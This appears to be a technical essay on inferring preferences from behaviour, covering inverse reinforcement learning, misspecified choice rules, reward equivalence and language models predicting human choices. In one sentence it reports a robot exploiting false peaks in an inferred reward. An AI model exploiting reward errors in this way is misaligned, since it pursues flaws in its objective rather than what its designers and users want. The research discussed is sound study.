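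How much we can learn about a person's preferences depends on how much we assume about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still finding out what is best for her. Suppose we assume only that her average loss from choosing badly approaches zero over time. We can then infer which action she likes best in each situation, but in general not how she ranks the others. For the office worker, we would infer that she likes fruit best when choosing ahead and cake best at the trolley, as in the greedy pair. If we instead assume Boltzmann rationality, we can bound the error in the whole inferred reward, and the bound depends on how often she was in each situation. But this assumption is demanding, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person has to know exactly how good every option is.

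### The smart pantry with perfect predictions

The inversion problem that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe arises from the same gap between behaviour and what people want. They argue that more data alone will not solve it, and the planner–reward theorem supports this claim in the extreme case of complete data.

Suppose their smart pantry predicts its owner's behaviour perfectly, including that she buys small bags of Doritos when she does her own shopping and finishes large bags when they are in the cupboard. One explanation that fits this behaviour is that she always acts rationally and wants Doritos more when there are large bags in the house. Another is that she always wants the same moderate amount but loses control when a large bag is in front of her. If the pantry's designers adopt the first explanation, they will conclude that it is serving her well, but under the second it has put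 her in a situation where she reliably acts against her own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same worry about manipulative advertisements, which change what people buy and may lead an algorithm to infer that those people love the product.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's account supports the second explanation because, in a note, they define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. This definition is plausible, but it is a normative assumption that no record of snacking could confirm.

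Their example of baseball umpires shows that the problem is much easier when an independent standard exists. The official strike zone is a rectangle, but umpires actually call strikes in an irregular oval, and an algorithm trained on their calls would learn the oval. We can tell that the difference is error because the rule book defines the rectangle, but nothing comparable defines what the office worker should want from the trolley.

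### Does the result depend on the programming language?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and we could invent a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the present-bias pair, making that pair the simplest explanation. For any two languages, the complexity they assign to the same explanation can differ by at most a fixed amount, but we can choose languages that make this amount as large as we like.

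Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which a short program can carry out steps such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. Ordinary programming languages qualify, although there is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language. The objection is correct, but someone who picks a language because it makes the present-bias pair short has already decided which explanation to favour, and has put the normative assumption into the language.

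The human mind may work like such a language. The explanation that she wanted fruit but couldn't resist the cake seems simple to us. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging rationality to social skills, which also come easily to people but are very hard to write down as an algorithm.

### People infer each other's preferences all the time

The office worker's colleagues would probably agree about what she wants, even though they have seen far less of her behaviour than a perfect predictor could predict. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too. If the colleagues agree, they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and those assumptions can't have come from observed behaviour alone.

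This explains how agreement is possible, but it doesn't make the colleagues right. They could all share a mistaken assumption.

Asking her would not by itself settle what she prefers, because her policy covers what she says as well as what she eats. If she says "I wish I hadn't had the cake", all five pairs can account for the remark. In the greedy pair, for example, she gets a reward for making it. Most of us would take the remark as strong evidence of her preferences, but to treat it as sincere and accurate, we have to assume something about how her words relate to those preferences. That assumption is usually a good one, though people sometimes give different answers about their own values when the questions come in a different order.

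### Could a language model supply the missing assumption?

Language models learn from text full of remarks about temptation, regret and foolish decisions. A model may therefore have learned how people separate preferences from mistakes without anyone writing down a rule for doing so.

Liu and colleagues, whose test with gambles came up in the previous section, provide some evidence for this. They also gave language models from 2024 a task with 47 observations, based on an earlier psychology experiment in which people saw which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's.

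A model like this can supply a learned normative assumption, which may be enough for many practical purposes. Given the five explanations of the office worker's snacks, it would very likely reject the one in which she hates fruit and always picks what seems worst. This is consistent with the theorem, because the model has learned from people's judgements about behaviour and uses those judgements as a guide to what others want.

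It does not show whether those judgements are right. GPT-4o and people both made inferences close to those of a model that assumes rational choice. But as the test with gambles showed, people choose less rationally than language models predict. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict how monkeys would choose between the gambles, its answers came closer to people's actual choices than its predictions about people had. GPT-4o seems to have learned how people interpret each other, including their tendency to assume too much rationality. An assistant that made this assumption about the office worker would too readily conclude that she wanted the cake.

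A newer model might predict human judgements even better, but it would still be predicting what people say about mistakes. Where Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, its developers would have to decide whose explanation to use, even if the model predicted both accurately.

### Known preferences, unknown behaviour

So far we have assumed that the caterer knows the office worker's entire policy. Real records cover only some situations. With such records, we may be unable to predict what someone will do in a new situation, even if we know exactly what they want.

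In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much we can still predict. They write about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to anyone who maximises expected utility. They assume that we know what the agent is trying to achieve, and that it has correct beliefs about what its actions do in the environment where we observe it, though it may be wrong about why they have those effects.

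In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. It wants as many patients as possible to recover. A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so it prescribes B. Doctors then consider using it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that 40% of the original patients already had. The AI could hold either of two causal models, both of which match everything that happened to the original patients:

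| | A works | B works | The AI prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients | 40% | 60% | B |
| New patients, according to one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| New patients, according to the other model | 80% | 40% | A |

Since we can't tell which model the AI holds, we can't tell what it will prescribe.

We can still work out a range for the AI's preference. Among the 40% of original patients who already had the new blood pressure, B worked for everyone and A for half. The second drug changes nothing for these patients, so the same results hold for them in the new setting. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure, so each treatment's success rate among them could be anything from 0% to 100%. In the new setting, A therefore works for between 20% and 80% of all patients, and B for between 40% and 100%. The AI's preference for B over A, measured as the difference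 in success rates, can be anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

More generally, if a share *q* of the original patients already had the new blood pressure, the range is 2(1 − *q*) wide. If B worked for everyone at that blood pressure and A for half, as in the example, we could rule out A only if *q* were above two thirds. If *q* is 5%, the range is 1.9 wide out of a possible 2. Good predictions in one setting therefore guarantee little about another unless the two overlap a great deal.

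Bellot and colleagues prove that watching the agent in more environments can narrow the range. But if we know that something will change and not how, the range is at its widest, from −1 to 1, whatever we have observed.

The range in the example widens to between −0.55 and 0.88 if the AI's beliefs about the original patients are slightly inaccurate. It also widens if we are less sure of the AI's goal. If the AI is pursuing its own idea of health, and counts at least 90% of the patients who recover as healthy, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If we know nothing about how the AI's goal relates to recovery, the range goes back to −1 to 1, and we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

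## How wrong are inferred preferences when the assumed choice rule is wrong?

Nobody has a fully accurate choice rule. A small error in the rule often causes only a small error in the inferred preference, but an analyst can also use a rule that predicts nearly every choice and still infer the opposite of what someone wants.

### Good predictions, wrong preferences

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces how people behave. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, compares this to fitting a straight line to a curve. More data won't fix this, because the best line depends on which part of the curve the data come from.

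The problem is worse for preferences because they are latent variables, which appear in the model but are never observed. Steinhardt's example is a shop that records which drinks people buy but not the weather. Suppose a customer chooses a cold drink on 90% of warm days and 20% of cool days, and there are equally many of each. Cold drinks then make up 55% of her choices, so a logit model fitted without the temperature implies that she is nearly indifferent (log-odds of 0.2). But she strongly prefers cold drinks on warm days (log-odds of 2.2) and other drinks on cool days (−1.4). The model predicts her average correctly until a heatwave changes the mix of warm and cool days. If the shop charges more for cold drinks in summer, the model could also mistake the effect of temperature for an effect of price and infer that she likes paying more.

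In a companion post, Steinhardt and Evans list similar errors in inverse reinforcement learning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and we assume she knew, we will infer that she wanted a walk. Someone else takes a drug that doesn't work, perhaps because he believes it does, because he picked up the wrong pill, or because he wants the side effects. If a program doesn't model forgetting, it may infer that a person who keeps forgetting her passwords enjoys resetting them.

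They also simulated a woman with nine days to write a paper. She loses 1 point for doing the work, whichever day she does it, and finishing later is very slightly worse. A perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all, but she puts it off until the last day. After she had waited six days, a model that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the work. When she wrote it, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the work.

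Such errors are especially hard to detect from predictive accuracy when people follow long-term plans. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes her real goal could predict every day correctly, but if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues that goal and mispredicts a few days, it scores worse than the wrong model.

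Steinhardt suggests judging an inferred preference by how well it predicts choices in many situations, including ones unlike those in the training data. This would expose the errors about the drinks and the boring task. He admits that it is unclear how to train a model this way, since we usually have no data from the other situations. Even if an inferred preference predicts choices correctly in every situation, a different preference may predict them equally well, as with the five explanations of the office worker's snacks.

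### When is an inferred reward close enough?

We can't measure the error in an inferred reward just by comparing its numbers with those of the true reward, because very different numbers can describe the same preference. Opposite preferences can also have almost identical numbers. For example, rewards of 0.01 for fruit and 0 for cake describe a preference for fruit, and swapping the two numbers reverses it.

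*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses two standards for judging whether two reward functions are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. For example, a reward function that gives fruit 3, nuts 2 and cake 1 and another that gives fruit 3, nuts 1 and cake 2 meet only the weaker standard, because both make fruit the best choice but they rank nuts and cake differently.

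Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when we can turn one into the other by a combination of these changes:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- reward shaping, which turned the man who dislikes the gym into one who enjoys it
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average (if a gym session works half the time, 4 points when it works and 0 when it fails is equivalent to 2 points either way)

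For rewards that are not equivalent, they define a distance from 0 to 1 that ignores these three kinds of difference. At 0, the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. Acting on the wrong reward can lose only a small share of what is at stake if the distance is small, but the loss can be large if the distance is large.

Now let *p* be the choice rule a person follows and *q* the rule the analyst assumes. Her reward *R* leads to the policy *p*(*R*), and the analyst looks for a reward *R̂* that would produce the same policy under his rule:

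*q*(*R̂*) = *p*(*R*)

For the assumed rule *q* to be robust to the error, every such *R̂* must be equivalent to *R*, whatever *R* is. Skalse and Abate also require that *q* can account for every policy *p* might produce, and that inference with *q* would give a reward equivalent to *R* if *q* were correct.

### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate apply this test to the three most common choice rules. The simplest is that people always act optimally. This rule is not robust to any error, even by the weaker standard, because it assumes that people's actions change only when what is best for them changes.

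Boltzmann rationality is a better assumption, where a person plans as if she will make no mistakes later but chooses her current action with logit probabilities. An analyst who assumes this will still correctly identify the best policy for anyone who takes the best action most often and every other action at least sometimes, however she spreads her mistakes among the other actions. This covers many kinds of careless behaviour, but not the office worker if she prefers fruit and gives in to temptation, because her most frequent choice at the trolley is then wrong.

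The amount of noise is the only thing the analyst can get wrong and still rank every policy correctly. If the noise is twice what he assumes, every reward he infers is half as large as it should be, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Similarly, under the maximum-entropy rule, in which people's plans allow for their own future randomness, he can be wrong only about the weight on the entropy bonus.

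### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

None of the three choice rules is robust to even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or in the model of what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate show that, with such an error, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

The man who goes to the gym shows how this can happen. Suppose his discount factor is 0.89 and the analyst assumes 0.9. The man goes on 98% of days, so the advantage of going is 4 points. We know how much he values a day of being fit, and the analyst works out how unpleasant he must find the gym:

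| Value of a fit day | True cost of a session | Inferred cost | Advantage of going, using the inferred cost and his real discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 85 | 86 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 886 | 896 | −6 |

In the last row, a planner that combined the inferred reward with the man's real discount factor would keep him at home every day. It would rank all his policies in reverse order, even though the analyst's model fits his attendance perfectly. An error about how reliably the gym works has a similar effect. If sessions make him fit 99% of the time and the analyst assumes they always do, the future benefit is again off by about 1%.

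The reversal requires two very large numbers that almost cancel out. If a fit day is worth 10 points, the same mistake does almost no harm. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover all possible rewards, including extreme ones, so they rule out a guarantee but don't show that a typical inference will fail. Knowing that the man's true reward is moderate would not restore the guarantee, because the method might still return an extreme reward that fits his behaviour. We would have to restrict both the true and the inferred reward, for instance by considering only rewards within some limit. Skalse and Abate show that some such restrictions can avoid the negative results, but only if the true reward satisfies them.

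Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. If someone chooses fruit over cake 50.2% of the time, they seem to prefer fruit slightly, but at 49.8% they would seem to prefer cake. Skalse and Abate prove that no choice rule in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward can prevent such reversals. Their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent, and they accept that such cases may be unlikely.

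### When better models give better preferences

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure error in the choice rule by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which the assumed rule's log-probability for a person's action falls below the true one. They measure error in the inferred reward by the squared difference between the true and inferred reward parameters.

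Their first result is that when actions can take any value on a continuous scale, an arbitrarily small divergence can produce an error more than half as large as the largest possible one. In a version of their example, a woman sets a dial between 0 and 1, usually near the setting she likes. We see her choose 0.9 and infer that she likes high settings. But suppose that people who like settings very close to 0 are also unusually drawn to a tiny interval around 0.9, a trillionth of the dial wide. They are a billion times more likely to stop there than we assume, but they still do so only about once in a thousand tries, so our model describes their behaviour well overall. Yet a setting of exactly 0.9 is now overwhelming evidence that she likes low settings.

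Hong and colleagues point out that this requires a bias at exactly the point where we happened to observe her. They prove a much better result for choice rules that are *strongly log-concave*. This means that if we plot the log-probability of an action against the reward parameters, the curve always bends downwards by at least some amount *c*. On average over possible datasets,

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × divergence

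Halving the error in the choice rule therefore halves the limit on the error in the reward. The condition excludes people like the woman with the dial, whose attraction to 0.9 appears suddenly when her preferred setting is close to 0. For a logit choice between two options, the curvature is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of choosing one of them. If *P* ranges from 2% to 98%, *c* is about 0.02 and the multiplier 2/*c* is about 100, so the guarantee is weak when people choose almost the same way every time.

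Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor is at most proportional to the error in that factor. The limit is also proportional to the largest possible reward, so it can be too loose to contradict Skalse and Abate. For the man with two actions and discount factors of 0.89 and 0.9, it is about 3.6 times that reward, which guarantees very little if a fit day might be worth 1,000 points. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which excludes the alternatives created by reward shaping. Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true, that the squared difference is a poor measure of how much two rewards disagree, and that nobody has shown when to expect log-concavity. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails.

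Their experiments support the optimistic result in simple cases. In one, simulated people crossed a grid towards a goal while avoiding lava, and could stop early for a smaller reward. Some underestimated the chance of slipping and others were too impatient. In another, ten real people played Lunar Lander, a game about trying to land a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate them and inferred the pad's position from the network's behaviour. As they moved the assumed choice rule from near-perfect play towards the network's, the inferred position became more accurate, with no sudden jumps.

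This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. The experiments therefore could not include the kind of ambiguity that makes it hard to tell whether someone enjoys the gym or wants to be fit.

### Mistakes can be informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person's preferences are often easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's, if we know what kind of mistakes the irrational person makes. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random errors, excessive optimism, overconfidence about controlling chance events, and short-sightedness. They used simulations because nobody knows the true reward that an inference about a real person should recover.

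In small random environments with 64 possible rewards, seven of the eight kinds of bias could, at some strength and with enough data, make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory. Biased behaviour can be more informative because rational people with different preferences often do the same thing. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much she cared about speed, so her behaviour gave almost no information about which of four rewards she had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if she cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if she cared a lot. Her behaviour gave about as much information as ruling out two of the four rewards.

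The office worker's present bias can help in the same way. Without this bias, her choices would depend only on *h* − *c*, the difference between fruit's long-run benefit and cake's immediate pleasure. If we know how strong her bias *b* is, we can work out both *h* and *c*, because temptation affects her two choices differently.

The same mistakes lead to bad inferences if we model them wrongly. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the inferences were sometimes worse than making none. If 64 possible rewards are equally likely at first, each has a probability of 1.6%. A wrong model can put so much probability on another reward that the true one ends up with far less than 1.6%. In one case, a short-sighted person took a small reward nearby because she had not considered a larger one farther away. Under the Boltzmann model, her choice implied that she valued the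 small reward nearly as much as the larger one.

An approximate model of the bias was often enough to improve the inferences. Assuming the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength usually worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. So did confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limited planning horizon. An approximate model is also enough for the office worker. Her trolley choices alone would point to cake if we ignored present bias, but every value of *b* between 0 and 1 implied that she prefers fruit. These simulations are good evidence for including the main biases in the model even when we can't measure them precisely, but they don't show which biases a real person has.

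### Do people judge by reward or by regret?

Developers also need a choice rule when they learn from people's judgements instead of their actions. For example, they may train a robot by showing someone two short clips of its behaviour and asking which is better. They usually assume that the person compares the total reward collected in each clip, with logit noise. The AI researcher Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead compare regret, meaning how much worse the behaviour was than the best available, and found that this predicted people's comparisons better. This is plausible, since most of us would prefer a robot that walks towards its goal to one that walks away, even if neither arrives before the clip ends.

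The assumed choice rule can greatly change the inferred reward. In the original example of the man who dislikes the gym, a session is worth −5 points to him, a fit day is worth 10, and his discount factor is 0.9. He compares a clip of himself at the gym with one of himself on the sofa. If he judges by reward collected, he prefers the sofa clip by 5 points. If he judges by regret, he prefers the gym clip by 4 points, because skipping a session avoids a loss of 5 points but gives up 9 points of discounted future fitness.

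Suppose he judges by regret but the developers assume he judges by reward. They will infer that he gets 4 points more from being at the gym than from being on the sofa, and conclude he enjoys being there. An assistant trained on this reward would send him to the gym even when the equipment is broken. If instead he judges by reward but they assume regret, they will conclude he is better off staying at home.

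If the developers correctly assume regret, they can work out what he should do while the gym works normally, but not why, because a man who enjoys the gym by 4 points would give the same answers. If people really judged clips by the reward collected, as is usually assumed, their answers would reveal more about what they want. The developers could then tell the two men apart, because the one who enjoys the gym would choose it and the other would choose the sofa.

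### Acting without a single answer

An explicit model of preferences gives a definite estimate, which may be wrong, and more data can reduce the estimate's uncertainty without making it more accurate. A model that only predicts behaviour avoids this error because it doesn't infer preferences. If we add preferences to it but leave the choice rule completely flexible, we can't determine from the observed choices which of the five explanations of the office worker's snacks is right.

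One way to limit both risks is to keep every reward that fits the data under some plausible choice rule, then choose an action that does acceptably under all of them. Skalse and Abate similarly recommend considering methods that act cautiously in case the inferred reward is wrong.

Suppose the caterer is confident that the office worker has present bias, but knows only that *b* is between 0.5 and 0.9. Fruit is better for her by 1.5 to 2.8 points across that range, so he can send her fruit every week without finding out the exact value of *b*.

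If he also allows that she may order fruit for show, cake may be better by 0.41 points. She could lose up to 2.8 points a week if he always sends cake, but at most 0.41 if he always sends fruit. Mixing the two reduces the largest possible loss a little further. If he sends fruit in a share *f* of weeks, her average loss is at most 2.8(1 − *f*) if she prefers fruit and 0.41*f* if she prefers cake. These two limits are equal when *f* is about 0.87, and her average loss is then at most 0.36 points a week under either explanation.

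This calculation treats a point as worth the same in both models. Each model measures utility in units of the noise in her choices, so the comparison is reasonable only if the noise means the same thing in both. The guarantee also fails if her true reward is not on the caterer's list. Adding more rewards makes that less likely but weakens the guarantee. If he includes the explanation in which she hates fruit as much as she likes it under the present-bias model, he would again alternate between fruit and cake.

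## How can a learned model of behaviour be turned into a model of preferences?

A behaviour predictor has no variable for what a person wants, so inferring preferences from it requires adding something. Researchers have added an assumed choice rule, examples of behaviour with known rewards, or a language model's own choices. Making the predictor more accurate can't correct a wrong assumption at this step.

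### Assume a choice rule and solve for the reward

The most direct method is to assume that people follow the logit rule and work out which reward would produce the predicted behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows how to do this with standard tools.

The method starts with a network that has learned the probability π(*a* | *s*) of each action *a* in each state *s*. If we define the reward as log π(*a* | *s*), a logit chooser with that reward behaves exactly as the network predicts. The exponentials of these rewards add up to 1 in every state, so the soft Bellman equation gives every state a value of log 1, or zero. The future then makes no difference to the choice, and the long-run value of each action is log π(*a* | *s*).

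For the man who goes to the gym on 98% of days, this reward is −0.02 for going to the gym and −4.02 for staying on the sofa. It fits his attendance perfectly, but only because it assigns a higher reward to whatever he does more often.

Every other reward that fits differs from this one by reward shaping. To choose among them, we have to specify how good some action, or some mixture of actions, is in each state. Let μ be the mixture and *g*(*s*) its average reward. The method, called GenPQR, then has three steps:

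1. Train a classifier on the observed choices and take the logarithm of its probabilities, *u*(*s*, *a*).
2. Find the function *Q* for which *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *u*(*s*, *a*) − *g*(*s*) + β E[*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)], where β is the discount factor, *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ follows the mixture μ. We can start with *Q* = 0, calculate the right-hand side for every record, fit a regression to the results, and repeat.
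3. Calculate the reward as *r*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q̄*(*s*) + *g*(*s*), where *Q̄*(*s*) is the average of *Q* in that state under μ.

In the gym example, let μ be "always stay on the sofa" and β be 0.9. If we set the sofa's reward to zero on every day, *Q* is −36.2 for the gym and −40.2 for the sofa. The gym's reward is then 4, which describes a man who enjoys it. If we set the sofa's reward to 10 on days when he is fit and 0 otherwise, the same attendance gives a different answer:

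| | *Q*, gym | *Q*, sofa | Reward, gym | Reward, sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | −55.2 | −50.2 | 5 | 10 |
| Unfit | −45.2 | −40.2 | −5 | 0 |

This is the case of the man who dislikes the gym but goes to be fit. Both cases use the same classifier and regressions and differ only in our choice of *g*.

We can sometimes estimate *g* from other data. Suppose the man rates each day without recording what he did, and his ratings equal his rewards on average. If he dislikes the gym, he will rate fit days 10 points higher than unfit days, but if he enjoys it and doesn't care about fitness, he will rate them the same. In a simulation with 20 possible actions, adding 5,000 sequences of such outcome data cut the squared error in the estimated reward by 53%, compared with using only the known reward of one action. Adding 100 sequences made no clear difference.

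The simulated people followed the choice rule that the method assumes. Any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring fits a logit chooser with some reward, so the method also returns an answer for people who follow a quite different rule, with no sign that anything is wrong. For one-shot choices, the method amounts to reading preferences off the log-odds. For the office worker, this would again imply that she prefers fruit when ordering ahead and cake at the trolley.

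### Fit one utility function to many kinds of choice

Economists usually use separate utility functions for choices about bets, delayed payments and sharing money. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) tests whether a single function can cover all three if a neural network first translates the problems into a common form.

The data come from 1,000 American adults who each completed 26 price lists. Each row of a price list offers a choice, for example between a lottery ticket and a sure amount of money that rises from row to row. A person's answer is the row where she switches from one option to the other. The lists cover eight domains, including risk, delay, losses and sharing.

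Aguiar used TabFM, a tabular foundation model from Google. To predict a person's answer to one list, TabFM receives her answers to the other 25, some personal details, and 100 other people's answers to the target list. Just before its prediction, it computes 2,048 numbers that summarise the person and the problem. Aguiar compressed these to 128 and fitted one set of weights that turns them into a number *m* between 0 and 1. This is the predicted share of rows on which she picks the first option. If *s* is the share she would pick under a given answer, that answer has the utility

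*V* = −|*s* − *m*|

The same weights and the same formula apply to all 26 lists. The table gives the average error as a share of the list's length:

| Prediction | Average error | Within two rows of the real answer |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer to the list | 0.234 | 40% |
| One utility function | 0.141 | 66% |
| One utility function, fitted without the target domain | 0.149 | 63% |
| TabFM's own prediction | 0.125 | 71% |

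The single function keeps 85% of TabFM's improvement over the median, calculated as (0.234 − 0.141)/(0.234 − 0.125). It keeps 78% when Aguiar fits the weights without any answers from the target domain, although TabFM still receives other people's answers to the target list.

This utility measures how close an answer is to the one the model predicts. TabFM produces one summary for each person and list, not one for each lottery or payment, so Aguiar can rank possible answers to a list but not the options on it. The answer the model predicts for a person therefore counts as best for her. For example, some lists measure what people would pay for a lottery ticket, and others measure what they would accept to sell one. If the model predicts that a woman would pay $3 for a ticket but demand $7 to sell the same ticket, both answers count as ideal, just as cake would for the office worker at the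 trolley.

The model also does not measure how strongly she prefers one answer to another. On a list with ten rows and an *m* of 0.6, the formula gives the best answer a utility of 0 and the worst −0.6. With logit noise, their probabilities would be 12% and 7%, which are far too close to describe most people. Aguiar did not estimate the scale of the noise and tested only the most likely answer. The 85% is good evidence that people's choices in different domains have a common structure. To say which new lottery would make someone better off, we would need utilities for the lotteries themselves. Aguiar proposes extending the model in this way but has not estimated the extension.

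### Learn from behaviour with known rewards

If we knew what some people wanted, we could learn how their behaviour relates to it and use that to infer what other people want. Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict a simulated person's behaviour, including her mistakes, from her reward. To infer a new person's reward, they kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the predicted behaviour matched hers. The method worked only in small grid worlds.

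Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to go straight from behaviour to reward. Each training example pairs some behaviour *T* with the true reward *R*(*s*) of various states, and the network *f* learns to minimise the average of

(*f*(*T*, *s*) − *R*(*s*))²

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output provably approaches the average of the rewards that the behaviour could indicate, weighted by their probability. Suppose the training data include many people who order fruit ahead and take cake at the trolley, of whom 70% prefer fruit by 2 points and the rest prefer cake by 0.41. For the office worker, the network would predict that fruit is better by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 0.41, or about 1.3 points. Acting on this average gives the highest expected reward, because a policy's expected total is the same whether we average the possible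 rewards before or after adding them up.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it in the right place. The demonstrations showed an arm reaching towards the goal without ever touching the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Three imitation methods made no progress. The network also worked well on demonstrations that were consistently wrong, such as those in which the arm reached for the mirror image of the goal, because it could learn to reverse the error. On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, the direct method matched or beat theirs for every kind of mistake.

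These results took a lot of data. The network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and the true reward of 10,000 states. When the labelled states did not cover places the robot later explored, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks there, which the robot learned to exploit.

New behaviour must also come from the same distribution as the training data. A network trained only on arms that reach for the mirror image of the goal will put the goal on the wrong side when an arm reaches straight for it. To train a network on people, we would need a group whose true rewards we know and who make the same mistakes as everyone else. Experimenters can give participants a goal and pay them for reaching it, but an assigned goal probably doesn't tempt people the way cake does. If we instead label people's rewards using their own considered answers, those labels contain the normative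 assumption, and the network will learn it. Schwarzer and colleagues used only scripted robots and simulated planners, and leave open how to work with rewards that have to be estimated.

### Find what a theory has missed

A learned model of behaviour can also help researchers improve an explicit theory of choice. In 2020, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed a method for this called scientific regret minimisation. Some of a theory's wrong predictions are unavoidable, since the office worker's choice at the trolley varies from week to week. Researchers therefore look for choices that the learned model predicts well and the theory predicts badly, because these show a pattern that the theory could capture.

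Centaur's developers tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products that four experts had rated. They first used DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to generate an explanation of the participants' choices. In that explanation, people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 on a standard measure of misfit compared with Centaur's 72.5.

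The choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not were all like this one, where the participant chose product A:

| Expert's reliability | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | Positive | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Product B | Negative | Positive | Positive | Positive |

Product A has fewer positive ratings but the support of the best expert. The developers therefore replaced the two-step rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting ratings and following the best expert. The misfit fell to 71.7, slightly lower than Centaur's, and the new model is simple enough to understand.

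Choosing product A may look like a mistake, but A is almost as good a bet as B if the percentages are the experts' chances of being right and the experts err independently. The best expert favours A with odds of 9 to 1. The next two favour B with odds of 4 to 1 and 7 to 3, which multiply to 9.3 to 1.

We can do this calculation because one product really is better and the participants were trying to find it. With snacks, we could use the method to find that the office worker takes more fruit when a certain colleague is nearby. We would then add a term for the colleague to our theory, but we would still have to decide whether it belongs in her preferences or her choice rule. We also can't use the method to find a pattern that the predictor hasn't learned.

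### Ask a language model to choose

Language models learn from vast amounts of writing about what people enjoy, regret and envy. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own choices could therefore reveal what people value. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves.

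The researchers started with 28 stories about a person's work, family, friendships and death. They varied details at random, including income, age at death (from 60 to 90) and whether the person faced hardship at work. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. GPT-5.4 made its choices before the researchers published the human results, so it could not have learned those results in training.

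| | People | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with another person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with own choice when asked again | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Asking GPT-5.4 is a better way to predict which life a stranger would choose than asking another person, partly because people answer less consistently. If someone answers at random with probability ε and otherwise follows a fixed preference, two of their answers to the same question have a correlation of (1 − ε)². The correlation for people is 0.49, which implies that they answer at random 30% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4, or 6% with reasoning. After removing this noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that 80% of people share the majority's preference in a typical pair of lives. GPT-5.4 identified that preference in an estimated 86% of pairs, or 92% with reasoning, with a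 standard error of about 12 points.

They also estimated how much income people would trade for other things by dividing each detail's effect on the choices by the effect of income. Random answers weaken both effects equally, so the division cancels out the weakening. GPT-5.4's answers implied a value for longer life about 45% higher than people's answers did, and a weight on hardship at work about 30% lower. With only two such comparisons and wide margins of error, the researchers could not rule out that the true values were the same for the model and people. With reasoning, the model's answers implied a value for longevity more than twice as high as people's did, even though reasoning had improved its predictions of their choices.

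Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 was also biased by the order of the two stories, which affected its choices about five times as strongly as people's and in the opposite direction. Telling it a respondent's age, sex, family situation and answers to eight attitude questions did not noticeably improve the results, so the method reveals typical preferences, not those of a particular person.

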